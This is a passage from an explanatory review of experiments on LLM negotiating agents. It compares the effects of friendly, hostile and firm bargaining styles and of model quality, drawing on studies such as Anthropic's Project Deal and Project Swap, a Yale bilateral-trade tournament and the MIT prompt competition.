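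There are two reasons not to read too much into the size of the gaps. First, the cooperative and altruistic prompts describe agents that give things away, so their poor results reflect generous concessions and don't show that a pleasant tone loses money. Second, some of the counterparts bargained very badly. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, got more than 50 in only 16 of its 294 negotiations as seller. Its average price was so low that its losing sales must have averaged less than 39, below its cost of 40. A pushy buyer can do very well against a seller like that, but would presumably do less well against one that refused to sell below cost.

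### Threats, ultimatums and anger

Some of the personas above may have made threats, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of threats. It is hard to find an experiment that assigns threats or ultimatums to one model, withholds them from another and compares what the two earn, so there is very little evidence on whether threats earn a language model more when it negotiates with another.

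Researchers more often look for threats in completed conversations. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) includes a label for threatening language, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lists ultimatums and extreme opening demands among the tactics that models used. One model asked for five chips and offered nothing in return. Researchers can use labels like these to identify threats, but they can't easily measure how much a threat helps, since an agent may make one because a negotiation is already going badly.

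In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a small Google model bargain over how much of a road to give to self-driving cars and how much to human drivers. They recorded an escalation whenever a side that had been pressed or dismissed responded by claiming more road. Escalation occurred in all 330 failed negotiations but only 2.7% of the 750 successful ones.

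This pattern follows partly from the rules. The two sides agree only when their claims add up to no more than the whole road, so raising a claim necessarily moves them further from a deal. The researchers say the link isn't causal.

Unlike the persona studies, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) separates threats from tone. In its scripts, a model receives a threat from an airline that has been either calm or aggressive in a dispute over landing fees. But the paper doesn't test whether making threats is profitable, because the threats are scripted and its aim is to make bargaining safer for the side that receives them.

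The evidence on anger is better, and it goes against the hard-line view. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned buyers and sellers one of five emotions or none and had them negotiate sales of 350 real products, repeating the experiment with five models. Angry buyers closed 0.39% of their negotiations, compared with 15.33% for buyers with no assigned emotion and 28.91% for happy buyers.

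All these rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half the negotiations, which left no sensible deal. That applies equally to every emotion, so it can't explain why angry buyers did so much worse.

When buyers in this study reached a deal, happy buyers averaged 10.1% off the retail price, while fearful buyers, who were instructed to avoid risky concessions, averaged 17.4%. But fearful buyers reached a deal in only 3.5% of their negotiations. If buyers who don't reach a deal can still buy elsewhere at the retail price, happy buyers save an average of about 2.9% per negotiation and fearful buyers about 0.6%.

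Sellers made steep concessions to angry buyers, but the buyers turned the offers down, and 87% of their negotiations ended in a rejection. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports a similar result. GPT-4o agents with a disagreeable personality moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs but accepted a deal in only 1%, compared with 37% for ordinary agents.

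A model that plays a hostile character may get a good offer and then refuse it because accepting would be out of character. This differs from the problem in the MIT competition, where Jared Curhan's explanation was that warmth kept the counterpart engaged. The competitive persona may have done so well because one of its prompts told the agent, in the same sentence, to push aggressively and to spend as little as possible, which gave it a reason to accept a good price. The anger prompt told agents to respond firmly and resist requests for discounts, which is odd advice for a buyer, but Luca and colleagues report consistent results when the prompt named the emotion without giving the advice.

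### The Yale tournament

The largest test of firm offers is an April 2026 tournament, run mainly by Yale researchers and described in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models released in 2025 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. A profitable deal was possible for 400 of the products.

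The Yale researchers gave agents separate commands for talking and bidding, because in ordinary conversation it can be hard to tell whether "I might manage $80" is an offer. One command sends a non-binding message, another makes a formal offer, and a third accepts or rejects the other side's offer. A buyer can therefore complain that a laptop is overpriced and separately bid $950 for it.

The software can measure every opening offer and concession exactly, without interpreting prose. The tournament tests hard-line offers but does not measure whether the messages were polite.

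These results are for sellers, averaged over all five opponents, and cover only products on which a profitable deal was possible. The opening is a multiple of the seller's minimum price. The concession rate is the share of the remaining distance to that minimum that the seller gave up each round.

| Seller | Opening | Concession rate | Share of surplus per deal | Deal rate | Share over all negotiations |
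|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.54 | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |

The last column multiplies the share per deal by the deal rate, so an impasse counts as zero. OpenAI's o3 asked for far more than any other seller and kept the most surplus. It also had the highest deal rate, so it didn't have to give up deals to get better terms.

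The paper calls o3's concessions "calibrated", but as a seller o3 conceded faster than any other model. Because it opened high, it could look generous and still ask a high price. With a minimum price of $40, as in the chair case, o3's average opening would be about $122, and after giving up 55% of its margin it would still be asking $77. GPT-4.1 would open at $83 and, after conceding a slightly smaller percentage, ask $61.

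A hard-bargaining seller can find out how much each buyer will put up with. The researchers compare this to price discrimination, where a shop charges each customer the most that customer will pay. As seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of itself.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the effect of slow concessions more clearly. It opened at about the same level as GPT-4.1 but conceded more slowly. It kept about 15 percentage points more of the surplus per deal, while its deal rate was 3.5 points lower. This is the familiar trade-off between getting better terms and closing more deals, and here it strongly favored the firmer agent.

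For buyers, the opening is the fraction that the first bid cut from the seller's asking price.

| Buyer | Opening | Concession rate | Share of surplus per deal | Deal rate | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.51 | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% |
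| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.67 | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% |

Here, the more slowly a buyer conceded, the more surplus it kept, without exception. This is partly arithmetic, because a buyer that moves quickly towards its maximum tends to pay a price close to it. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but closed the fewest deals.

The researchers take this as a warning against agents that are agreeable by default. But Flash was also the least patient buyer, averaging 5.7 rounds per negotiation, and the researchers link its low deal rate to walking away. An agent that makes big concessions and then leaves is accommodating only on price. Flash's results show that quick concessions cost a lot, but not how an easygoing buyer that stayed to the end would do. As a seller, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1.

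Firm bidding also led sellers to accept deals they should have refused. On the 200 products for which no price suited both sides, o3 as buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. Because o3 almost never broke its own limit, these deals benefited its principal at the expense of the seller's.

### Tough styles or better models?

The main weakness of the Yale tournament is that it compares models without testing different styles on the same model. Every agent got the same instructions, which recommended aggressive opening offers and carefully paced concessions. If o3 followed that advice best, its high opening offer may be a sign of general competence, which could also explain why it closed so many deals. A weaker model that made the same opening offer might lose the sale.

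The evidence on high openings depends on one model. The other four sellers all opened between 1.97 and 2.14 times their minimum, a range too narrow to show much. Thousands of negotiations make each model's average precise, but five models is still a small sample.

The same researchers ran a training experiment that partly fills this gap. They trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate transcripts in which a stronger model negotiated with itself. The trained models held out for better terms. A second stage of training then rewarded them for the surplus they captured, but it scored surplus as zero both when a model sensibly walked away and when it closed a deal at a loss. As a result, the models again closed deals readily, and their share of the surplus per deal fell back to about where it had started.

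The table gives the share of surplus each version earned over all negotiations against GPT-4.1, again with an impasse counting as zero. Deal rates are in brackets.

| | Untrained | After imitation (firmer) | After the second stage (more yielding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model as buyer | 16% (70%) | 35% (86%) | 14% (70%) |
| Small model as seller | 26% (80%) | 43% (70%) | 25% (78%) |
| Larger model as buyer | 23% (97%) | 32% (72%) | 21% (96%) |
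| Larger model as seller | 38% (97%) | 29% (49%) | 40% (99%) |

The firmer version earned the most in three of the four rows, including two where it lost deals. The exception was the larger model as seller, where holding out raised its share of the surplus per deal from 39% to 58%. It failed to sell in half its negotiations, however, and ended up worse off. The same three wins and one loss appeared against o3-mini, which the models hadn't faced in training.

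This comparison is better evidence for hard bargaining than the tournament because it is within one model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of negotiating style, since imitation also taught the models to negotiate competently. That is probably why the small buyer closed more deals after it became firmer.

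## The case that the model matters more than its instructions

Both earlier cases assume that style has a large effect on what an agent earns. A third view is that a principal gains more from a better model than from telling the model to be nice or tough. The Yale tournament fits this view, since five models with the same instructions kept very different shares of the surplus. But showing that the model matters more than its instructions requires varying both in one market. Anthropic has done this twice, with its own employees as principals.

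### A market in employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first experiment. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents sell their unwanted belongings and gave each agent $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat program, with no further help from the employees.

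They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods, and only one run counted. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The owners didn't know about this. Because assignment was random, owners with better goods or better instructions were no more likely to get Opus.

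### What a stronger model was worth

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
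| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Selling price, adjusted for the buyer's model | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

Two extra deals is a lot, since the average agent in the real run took part in about 5.4 (186 deals with two agents each, shared among 69 people). The adjusted price effects are also large, at about 13% of the $20.05 average sale price for a seller and 12% for a buyer.

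Some of the other figures overstate the gap. Opus agents got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. But the two groups bought different goods, and the estimated difference for the same item is only $2.45. Anthropic warns that even the adjusted figures may be too high, because only completed deals have prices and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

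Opus users' extra deals may not have increased the market's total. Agents made 782 deals over the four runs, so the three runs that didn't count averaged 199, slightly more than the real run. There is therefore no sign that markets with Haiku agents made fewer deals. If Opus users mostly won deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, their advantage would shrink or vanish once everyone upgraded.

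The owners barely noticed any of this, so someone with a weak agent can't count on finding out from the results. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

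#### Larger gaps between models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses, in a simulated market. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for about 20,000 negotiations in all. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its own budget.

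One study compared DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with three weaker ones to work out what a weak agent costs its owner.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
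| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A buyer that pays an extra 2% loses a significant part of the available discount, because two strong agents settled only 6% below the retail price. GPT-3.5 lost half of that discount.

The 14.1% figure for sellers, which Zhu, Sun and colleagues present as a loss of earnings, is the fall in the price received. Profit falls by more. If an item costs the seller $70 and two strong agents would settle at $94, a 14.1% drop in price, to about $81, cuts the seller's profit from $24 to about $11, or by more than half.

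All these figures cover only the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal. Over all negotiations, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 closed many deals but earned very little profit on each.

The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-3.5 therefore gave weak buyers almost as large a discount as strong ones. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

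It is also hard to say which model is best. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in this study but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. In the Yale tournament, however, it had the highest deal rate of any seller. A principal who picks a model from one study's ranking could find that it does worse than expected in a different market.

#### Is it really ability?

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides ability, such as how agreeable their makers trained them to be. Zhu, Sun and colleagues partly controlled for this by testing six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, which is the study's best evidence that greater ability itself leads to better deals.

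Part of a stronger model's advantage is that it makes fewer blunders. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. Apart from these two models and Qwen2.5-14B, no model exceeded 3% on either measure. Some weaker models acting as buyers with a budget above the retail price told the seller their budget and then paid more than the listed price.

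A principal doesn't necessarily need a better negotiator to prevent these losses, because ordinary software can block any deal above the budget or below cost. The best bargainers also don't always follow limits most reliably. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate, at 0.4%, while o3's was 2.7%.

### What the instructions were worth

In Project Deal, owners could ask for any bargaining style. One was selling to coworkers and wanted to seem "nice and not a haggler". Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read all the interviews and marked which owners had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic compared those owners with everyone else, so its estimates don't separate the effect of friendly instructions from that of giving none.

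Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on anything measured. The estimated effect on an item's chance of selling was 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to $0.95 (p = 0.275).

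That adjustment makes sense if the aggressive owners had more valuable things to sell. But asking a high price is also one of the main ways to bargain hard. If two people own the same lamp and one tells the agent to ask twice as much, the adjustment removes much of the difference between them. The adjusted comparison is closer to a test of whether the word "aggressive" adds anything once the agent has been given an asking price.

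As in the MIT competition, people chose their own instructions, so owners who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much they wanted to sell.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, addresses this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check an agent's choices against its owner's taste.

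The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the agents' models and instructions. Since they chose the instructions themselves, the results no longer depend on what sort of person asks for a tough agent. They found that an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

Project Swap also suggests that neither a better model nor a better negotiating style can fully make up for a principal who hasn't said what they want. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their owners. An agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it probably is, but an agent with so rough an idea of its owner's taste can bargain very well for a book its owner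 doesn't want.

### Why the effect of instructions might look small

A small effect has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have bargained differently without changing what they earned. They may never have bargained differently, because the model ignored the instruction or followed it only in its choice of words. Or style may have had a real effect that the sample was too small to detect.

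If negotiating style doesn't matter, a principal gains nothing by working on it. If the model ignored its style instruction, a better-written prompt could still improve the outcome. If the sample was too small, the effect of style is still unknown.

#### The sample in Project Deal

The brackets below show approximate 95% ranges, estimated from the published p-values. Effects within a range are reasonably compatible with the data.

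| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells, in points | +6.6 (−0.2 to +13.5) | +5.2 (−7.7 to +18.1) |
| Selling price | +$2.68 (+$0.26 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.76 to +$2.66) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.42 to −$0.48) | +$0.56 (−$3.33 to +$4.45) |

The data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving buyers as much as $3.33 per item, more than the estimated saving from a better model. They are equally compatible with such instructions costing buyers a few dollars. The experiment would have needed roughly five times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving as large as the one from Opus.

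The two estimates for the chance of a sale are nearly the same size and neither is statistically significant, so they don't support the claim that the model matters more.

The result for sellers is more informative. The upper end of the range for aggressive instructions is about equal to the estimated benefit of Opus, so the instructions are unlikely to have a much larger effect than the model. This still needs some caution, because Anthropic gives the estimate in dollars but describes the outcome as the fraction of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent captured.

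The model probably did matter more than its instructions in this market, but there is too little data to say confidently that model quality mattered "much more", as Anthropic concludes. The model's effects on price were statistically significant and the instructions' effects weren't, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ significantly from each other. A rough calculation puts the difference between them at $1.73 for sellers (standard error about $1.50) and $3.01 for buyers (standard error about $2.20), and either could be chance.

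#### The cowboy and the bicycle

Anthropic doesn't think its agents were bad at following instructions. It cites an employee called Rowan, who asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent described itself tipping its hat and gazing at sunsets throughout.

This shows that Claude will adopt a tone, but not that an instruction changes the numbers it offers. When Rowan's agent tried to buy a broken folding bicycle, the seller's agent suggested $75. Rowan's agent, playing a tearful cowboy, offered $55. Despite the theatrics, it immediately accepted when the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65. In another run, with a Haiku agent selling, Rowan got the same bicycle for $38.

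If aggressive agents also used tough language and then split the difference, that could explain why they earned about the same as everyone else. Project Deal is therefore compatible with both the second and third explanations, and it gives little support to the first.

Other experiments also suggest that models can fail to follow their instructions closely. In the MIT competition, GPT-4o-mini needed a preface before it followed entrants' prompts closely. Once it did, the wording of the prompts made a large difference to earnings. Jeon and colleagues' personas, which told agents how to bid as well as how to behave, also made a large difference. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

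So the first explanation can't be true in general, but it could hold in a friendly market among colleagues where few sellers are desperate and nobody wants to look greedy.

Project Swap's dozens of reruns make chance a less likely explanation there than in Project Deal. But they don't help distinguish between the other two explanations, because an instruction that an agent ignores has no effect however many times researchers repeat the negotiation.

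#### Instructions about numbers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues can't directly settle whether the model matters more than its instructions, because they gave every model the same bargaining instructions. They mention sensitivity to prompts as a limitation. They did vary the budget line in the buyer's prompt, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

Buyers with low budgets got much larger discounts. The gap between the highest and lowest average discounts was nearly 9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points between the best and worst buyer models when GPT-3.5 was selling. Part of this gap is automatic, since a buyer that obeys a low budget can only accept a low price. But some buyers with generous budgets also accepted the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible.

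A principal may therefore gain more from changing a number in the prompt than from changing an adjective. For example, a buyer who is willing to pay $120 for a chair could tell the agent that the budget is $90, though the agent might then lose some worthwhile deals between $90 and $120. NegoMate's inflated price floor in the MIT competition was the same tactic applied to selling.

### A better model may just bargain harder

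In one of Anthropic's examples, a Haiku agent and an Opus agent each tried to sell the same lab-grown ruby for the same owner. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked for $60, attracted several buyers and sold the ruby for $65.

Opus opened 50% higher without being told to. If this example is typical, a good part of a stronger model's advantage comes from opening higher and conceding less, as advocates of hard bargaining recommend. It would then be misleading to say that the model matters more than how it bargains, because the stronger model would be earning more by bargaining harder.

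The ruby example alone doesn't prove this, and firm offers can't easily explain why Opus users also made two more deals each. Opus may have been better at spotting who wanted what, or at answering a buyer before someone else did. Researchers could test whether offers explain the price gap by having software set Haiku's opening price and concessions to those Opus would have chosen, while Haiku still wrote the messages. If Haiku then sold for as much as Opus, the gap would come from offers that anyone could put in a prompt. If it still sold for less, the stronger model must be doing something harder to copy.

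Whether the model matters more than its instructions depends on which models a researcher compares and how strong the instructions are. Opus and Haiku were the top and bottom of one company's range, and GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested it against DeepSeek-R1. A brief request for tough bargaining within a longer prompt is a much weaker change than several pages of advice on how to open and concede. A firm deciding between two similar models could easily find that the prompt matters more. Whichever model it chooses, it still has to write instructions, and knowing that the model matters more doesn't help it decide whether to make them friendly or tough.

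### How to tell whether style matters

These experiments need a manipulation check, a test of whether a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. In a drug trial, this might be a blood test to see whether patients took their pills. For a negotiating agent, researchers have to check tone and offers separately, since the cowboy shows that an agent can change one without much changing the other.

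The experiment could use the same owners and goods in every run and assign both the model and the instruction at random. Some agents would get a friendly instruction, some an aggressive one and some none. Raters who hadn't seen the instructions would then score each agent's messages for warmth and harshness. Software would record each agent's opening offer, how much the agent conceded each round and how often it walked away. This would be straightforward in a market like Project Deal, where the full negotiations are available as text.

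| Change in tone and offers | Effect on payoff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | Close to zero | The model ignored the instruction |
| Only tone changed | Close to zero, with a narrow range | Tone doesn't matter here, and firm offers remain untested |
| Both changed | Close to zero, with a narrow range | Style doesn't matter in this market |
| Both changed | Uncertain, with a wide range | The sample is too small |

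Researchers should decide in advance how narrow the range of possible effects must be. In Project Deal, a reasonable standard would be a range that excludes any effect as large as the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers. They also need to report both the deal rate and the price, since opposite effects on the two could cancel out.

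## Whether a friendly tone can go with firm offers

The studies that favour warmth and those that favour hard bargaining mostly compared different things. The MIT organisers looked mainly at how a designer wanted an agent to treat its counterpart. The Yale researchers measured opening demands and concessions, but not manners. So it could easily be true both that friendly agents close more deals and that agents with high opening demands get better prices.

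If so, a principal would want an agent that is both friendly in tone and firm in its offers, but it isn't obvious that one agent can be both. A very high price may sound unfriendly however nicely the agent puts it, and a model instructed to be kind may give money away.

### Three agents with the same chair

Vaccaro and colleagues print a prompt and a sample negotiation for each of three agents with very different scores. All three play the seller of the used chair, who could sell it to a store for $40, and face a buyer who could get a similar one for $120.

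| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Prices it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100, $90, $85 | Sold at $80 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150, $140, $140 | Impasse |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150, $135, $130, $128, $126 | Sold at $126 |

The seller Mr. Nice Guy had instructions to be nice whatever happened and to thank the other side for trying to "help". When it asked for $100, the buyer mentioned a $120 chair and requested a price closer to that. Taken literally, the buyer was asking to pay more, but Mr. Nice Guy cut its price to $90. The buyer then offered $80 and held to it, and Mr. Nice Guy accepted as "a gesture of goodwill". At that price it got $40 of the surplus, which was half. It could have thanked the buyer in much the same way while staying at $100.

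The scores don't capture everything about an agent's offers. The prompt for Mr. Nice Guy scored 20 for dominance, yet it suggests that an agent buying a table could promise to find the seller ten student customers and then offer $0, which is about as extreme as an opening offer can get.

The Art of the Deal had instructions to lie, issue ultimatums and use personal attacks, and it called one of the buyer's offers "laughable". But it also turned down $125 and then $120, either of which would have given it at least the whole $80 surplus. The buyer stayed courteous to the end and gave its budget as the reason for leaving. A polite agent that insisted on $140 would probably have lost this sale too.

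Therapist 2.0 was instructed to listen, name the other side's feelings and compliment them, but also to open with an extreme price, ignore the first counteroffer and never reveal its outside option. It opened at $150, the same as The Art of the Deal, then came down by $15, $5, $2 and $2 while asking about the buyer's plans for the chair. It threw in a small cushion and sold for $126, more than the buyer would have paid at the shop.

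Both of these sellers refused an offer of $125. Therapist 2.0 kept making small concessions, while The Art of the Deal made one of $10 and then stopped. Because they differed in their concessions as well as their tone, we can't tell which difference saved the sale. The three sellers also faced different buyers, and each sample is only one negotiation.

The two agents' overall results were about what the samples suggest. According to MIT Sloan, Therapist 2.0 was effective at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterparts satisfied, while The Art of the Deal struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. MIT Sloan gives no ranks or deal rates, so it isn't clear how far apart the two agents were.

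### Do warmth and dominance interfere with each other?

Walsh draws the general lesson that warmth alone wasn't enough and that agents also had to advocate for their own interests. One successful agent can't establish that, so it helps to look at the whole field. Vaccaro and colleagues added a term to their equation to test whether the effect of warmth depends on dominance:

*outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + d × (warmth × dominance)*

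In this version, one extra point of warmth changes the outcome by *b* + *d* × dominance. If *d* is zero, warmth has the same effect however dominant the agent is, and the effects of the two traits add up. If *d* is positive, each trait makes the other more valuable, and if it is negative, less valuable.

The paper's supplement reports 24 estimates of *d* for deals, payoffs and ratings, and only one is statistically significant. It comes from employment deals, where agents high on both scales created slightly less joint value than the separate effects would predict. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. The effect is also tiny, at about 11 points out of 4,300 for an agent 60 points higher on both scales.

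If the effects do add up, the main equation for the chair case gives these average earnings, with an impasse counted as zero:

| | Dominance 30 | Dominance 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth 30 | $22.81 | $26.41 |
| Warmth 90 | $26.41 | $30.01 |

Sixty points of either warmth or dominance add $3.60, and sixty points of each add $7.20. The combination also gets a better price, because in completed chair deals the estimated gain from dominance was larger than the estimated loss from warmth.

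This supports combining the two only where dominance raises earnings on its own. In the rental case, dominance had no detectable effect on earnings, so if the effects add up there, adding it to a warm agent would bring no detectable gain. The lack of an interaction means only that there is no sign that dominance reduces the benefit of warmth. To show that the combination is best, researchers would have to find that it earns more than either warmth or dominance alone.

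The test could also have missed a fairly large interaction. In the chair case, the estimate of *d* was −0.0004, with a standard error of the same size. For an agent 60 points higher on both scales, that means earning $1.44 less than the sum of the separate gains, with a 95% range from about $4.30 less to $1.40 more. At the low end, the loss would exceed the $3.60 that either trait adds in the table.

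A warm tone could also clash with a forceful manner but go well with high prices. The dominance score would not show this because it combines forcefulness and price.

Entrants seem to have assumed that they had to choose between warmth and dominance, though nothing in the interaction results suggests that they did. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant after they saw the first results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have led entrants to make this trade.

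### Same offer, different words

A cleaner test keeps an offer fixed and changes only the words around it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built this into TERMS-Bench, the benchmark whose simulated counterpart follows known rules. Each turn, the rules determine whether the counterpart accepts, rejects or makes an offer, and at what price. Separate settings for sentiment and strategic posture affect its message but not its move.

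Suppose the simulated buyer bids $70 for a chair, once in a friendly message and once in a tense one. If the agent under test counters with $95 to the friendly message and $105 to the tense one, the wording has changed its counteroffer by $10.

Responding to a counterpart's tone wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because wording can carry information. Each simulated counterpart has a hidden stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) that helps determine how it bargains. The researchers built six families of counterparts. Four differ in whether their wording reveals the stance and whether they respond mainly to their own private limits or to what the agent has just done. The fifth has erratic prices and uninformative wording, and the sixth bargains hard and uses language meant to apply pressure. An agent doesn't know which family it faces, so a drop in its results from one family to another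 can show whether it is reading the tone well or giving in to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,800 negotiations each. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals, but they differed in how much surplus they got and in how they used cues in the wording. The same friendly sentence may therefore help with some counterparts and have no effect on others. These differences between models don't show how much friendliness is worth on average. TERMS-Bench also varies the counterpart's tone, whereas a principal wants to know what happens when its own agent changes tone.

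### Different offers, with tone left out

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, did nearly the opposite. In their simulation, a freight broker haggles with a carrier, the trucking firm that will move the load. The broker wants a low rate and the carrier wants a high one. A formula sets all the broker's offers over ten rounds:

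*offer = floor + (round / 10)^(1/β) × (target − floor)*

The number β determines how early the broker concedes, so this definition of firmness doesn't involve tone. For a load with a floor of $1,800 and a target of $2,100, a broker with a β of 0.4 offers $1,853 in round 5, while one with a β of 3 offers $2,038. Both offer $2,100 in the last round.

In 105,000 negotiations against carriers that also followed fixed rules, the firmest broker (β = 0.6) reached agreement 66.0% of the time and kept 72.2% of the price range in those deals. The broker that conceded fastest (β = 2) reached agreement 72.3% of the time but kept only 63.6%. If failed negotiations count as zero, the firmest broker did slightly better, averaging 47.7% of the range compared with 46.0%. Tone did not affect this result.

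#### Five kinds of carrier

The carriers had five personas, defined by their concession rules:

- The cooperative carrier comes down steadily towards its cost.
- The tit-for-tat carrier matches the broker's concessions.
- The deadline exploiter barely moves until round 7 and then concedes quickly.
- The anchoring carrier opens near the top of the range, makes one big cut and then concedes 2% a round. It leaves after round 9 if the broker is still below the middle of the range.
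- The hardliner barely moves and leaves in round 8 if the broker hasn't covered 60% of the range.

The researchers ran each persona both as a fixed rule and as a language model whose prompt described the rule. In these results, the personas negotiated against the researchers' own version of the broker, which sets β according to how much room there is to bargain. "Savings" is the share of the price range that the broker kept, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal.

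| Carrier | Agreement, fixed rule | Agreement, language model | Broker's savings, fixed rule | Broker's savings, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81% | 86% |
| Tit-for-tat | 93.3% | 91.7% | 69% | 76% |
| Deadline exploiter | 100.0% | 71.6% | 66% | 59% |
| Anchoring | 24.4% | 63.0% | 38% | 56% |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% | 41% | 66% |

Each persona's figures in the fixed-rule column come from only 45 negotiations, and the hardliner's savings figure comes from just two deals. The hardliner's agreement rate is more reliable, because the same broker reached a deal in 4.6% of its negotiations with hardliners in the larger experiment.

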